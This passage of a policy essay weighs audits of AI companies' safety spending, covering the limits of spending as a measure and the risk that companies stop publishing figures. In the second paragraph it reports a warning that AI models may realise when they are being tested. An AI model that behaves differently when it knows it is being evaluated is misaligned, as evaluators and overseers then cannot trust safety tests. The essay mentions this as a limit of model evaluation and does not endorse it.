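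**The most serious objection is that spending is a poor measure of safety.** If a company wastes $400 million on bad research, an auditor will still confirm the amount. A company can also make its models much safer by delaying a release, but the delay will hardly appear in its safety budget. Critics might reasonably say that auditors should examine the models instead.

Examining the models has limits too. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic, in its draft prospectus, warned that developers may discover some capabilities only after release and that models may realise when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". While test results remain unreliable, there is more reason to look at spending, including whether a company is paying for research into better tests. A spending audit can establish that, as well as whether the company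 kept a promise about resources. It cannot show which model is safer, so no one should use the share to rank companies by safety.

**Companies may stop publishing figures.** Anthropic published its 6% figure voluntarily, which invited critics to call it too low. A competitor that published nothing avoided that criticism. If regulators then investigated Anthropic over a borderline project, other companies would learn not to publish figures. The main harm would be the loss of rough but honest estimates, since outsiders could not interpret an unsupported claim such as "20% of our compute" anyway.

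Regulators could make companies less reluctant to publish by treating honest mistakes differently from deception. A company that publishes its method, labels its estimates and corrects errors promptly should not face a penalty merely because an auditor classifies some projects differently. A company with an embarrassingly low share of safety spending would still not publish it unless the law required it to, and none of the American measures described here does.
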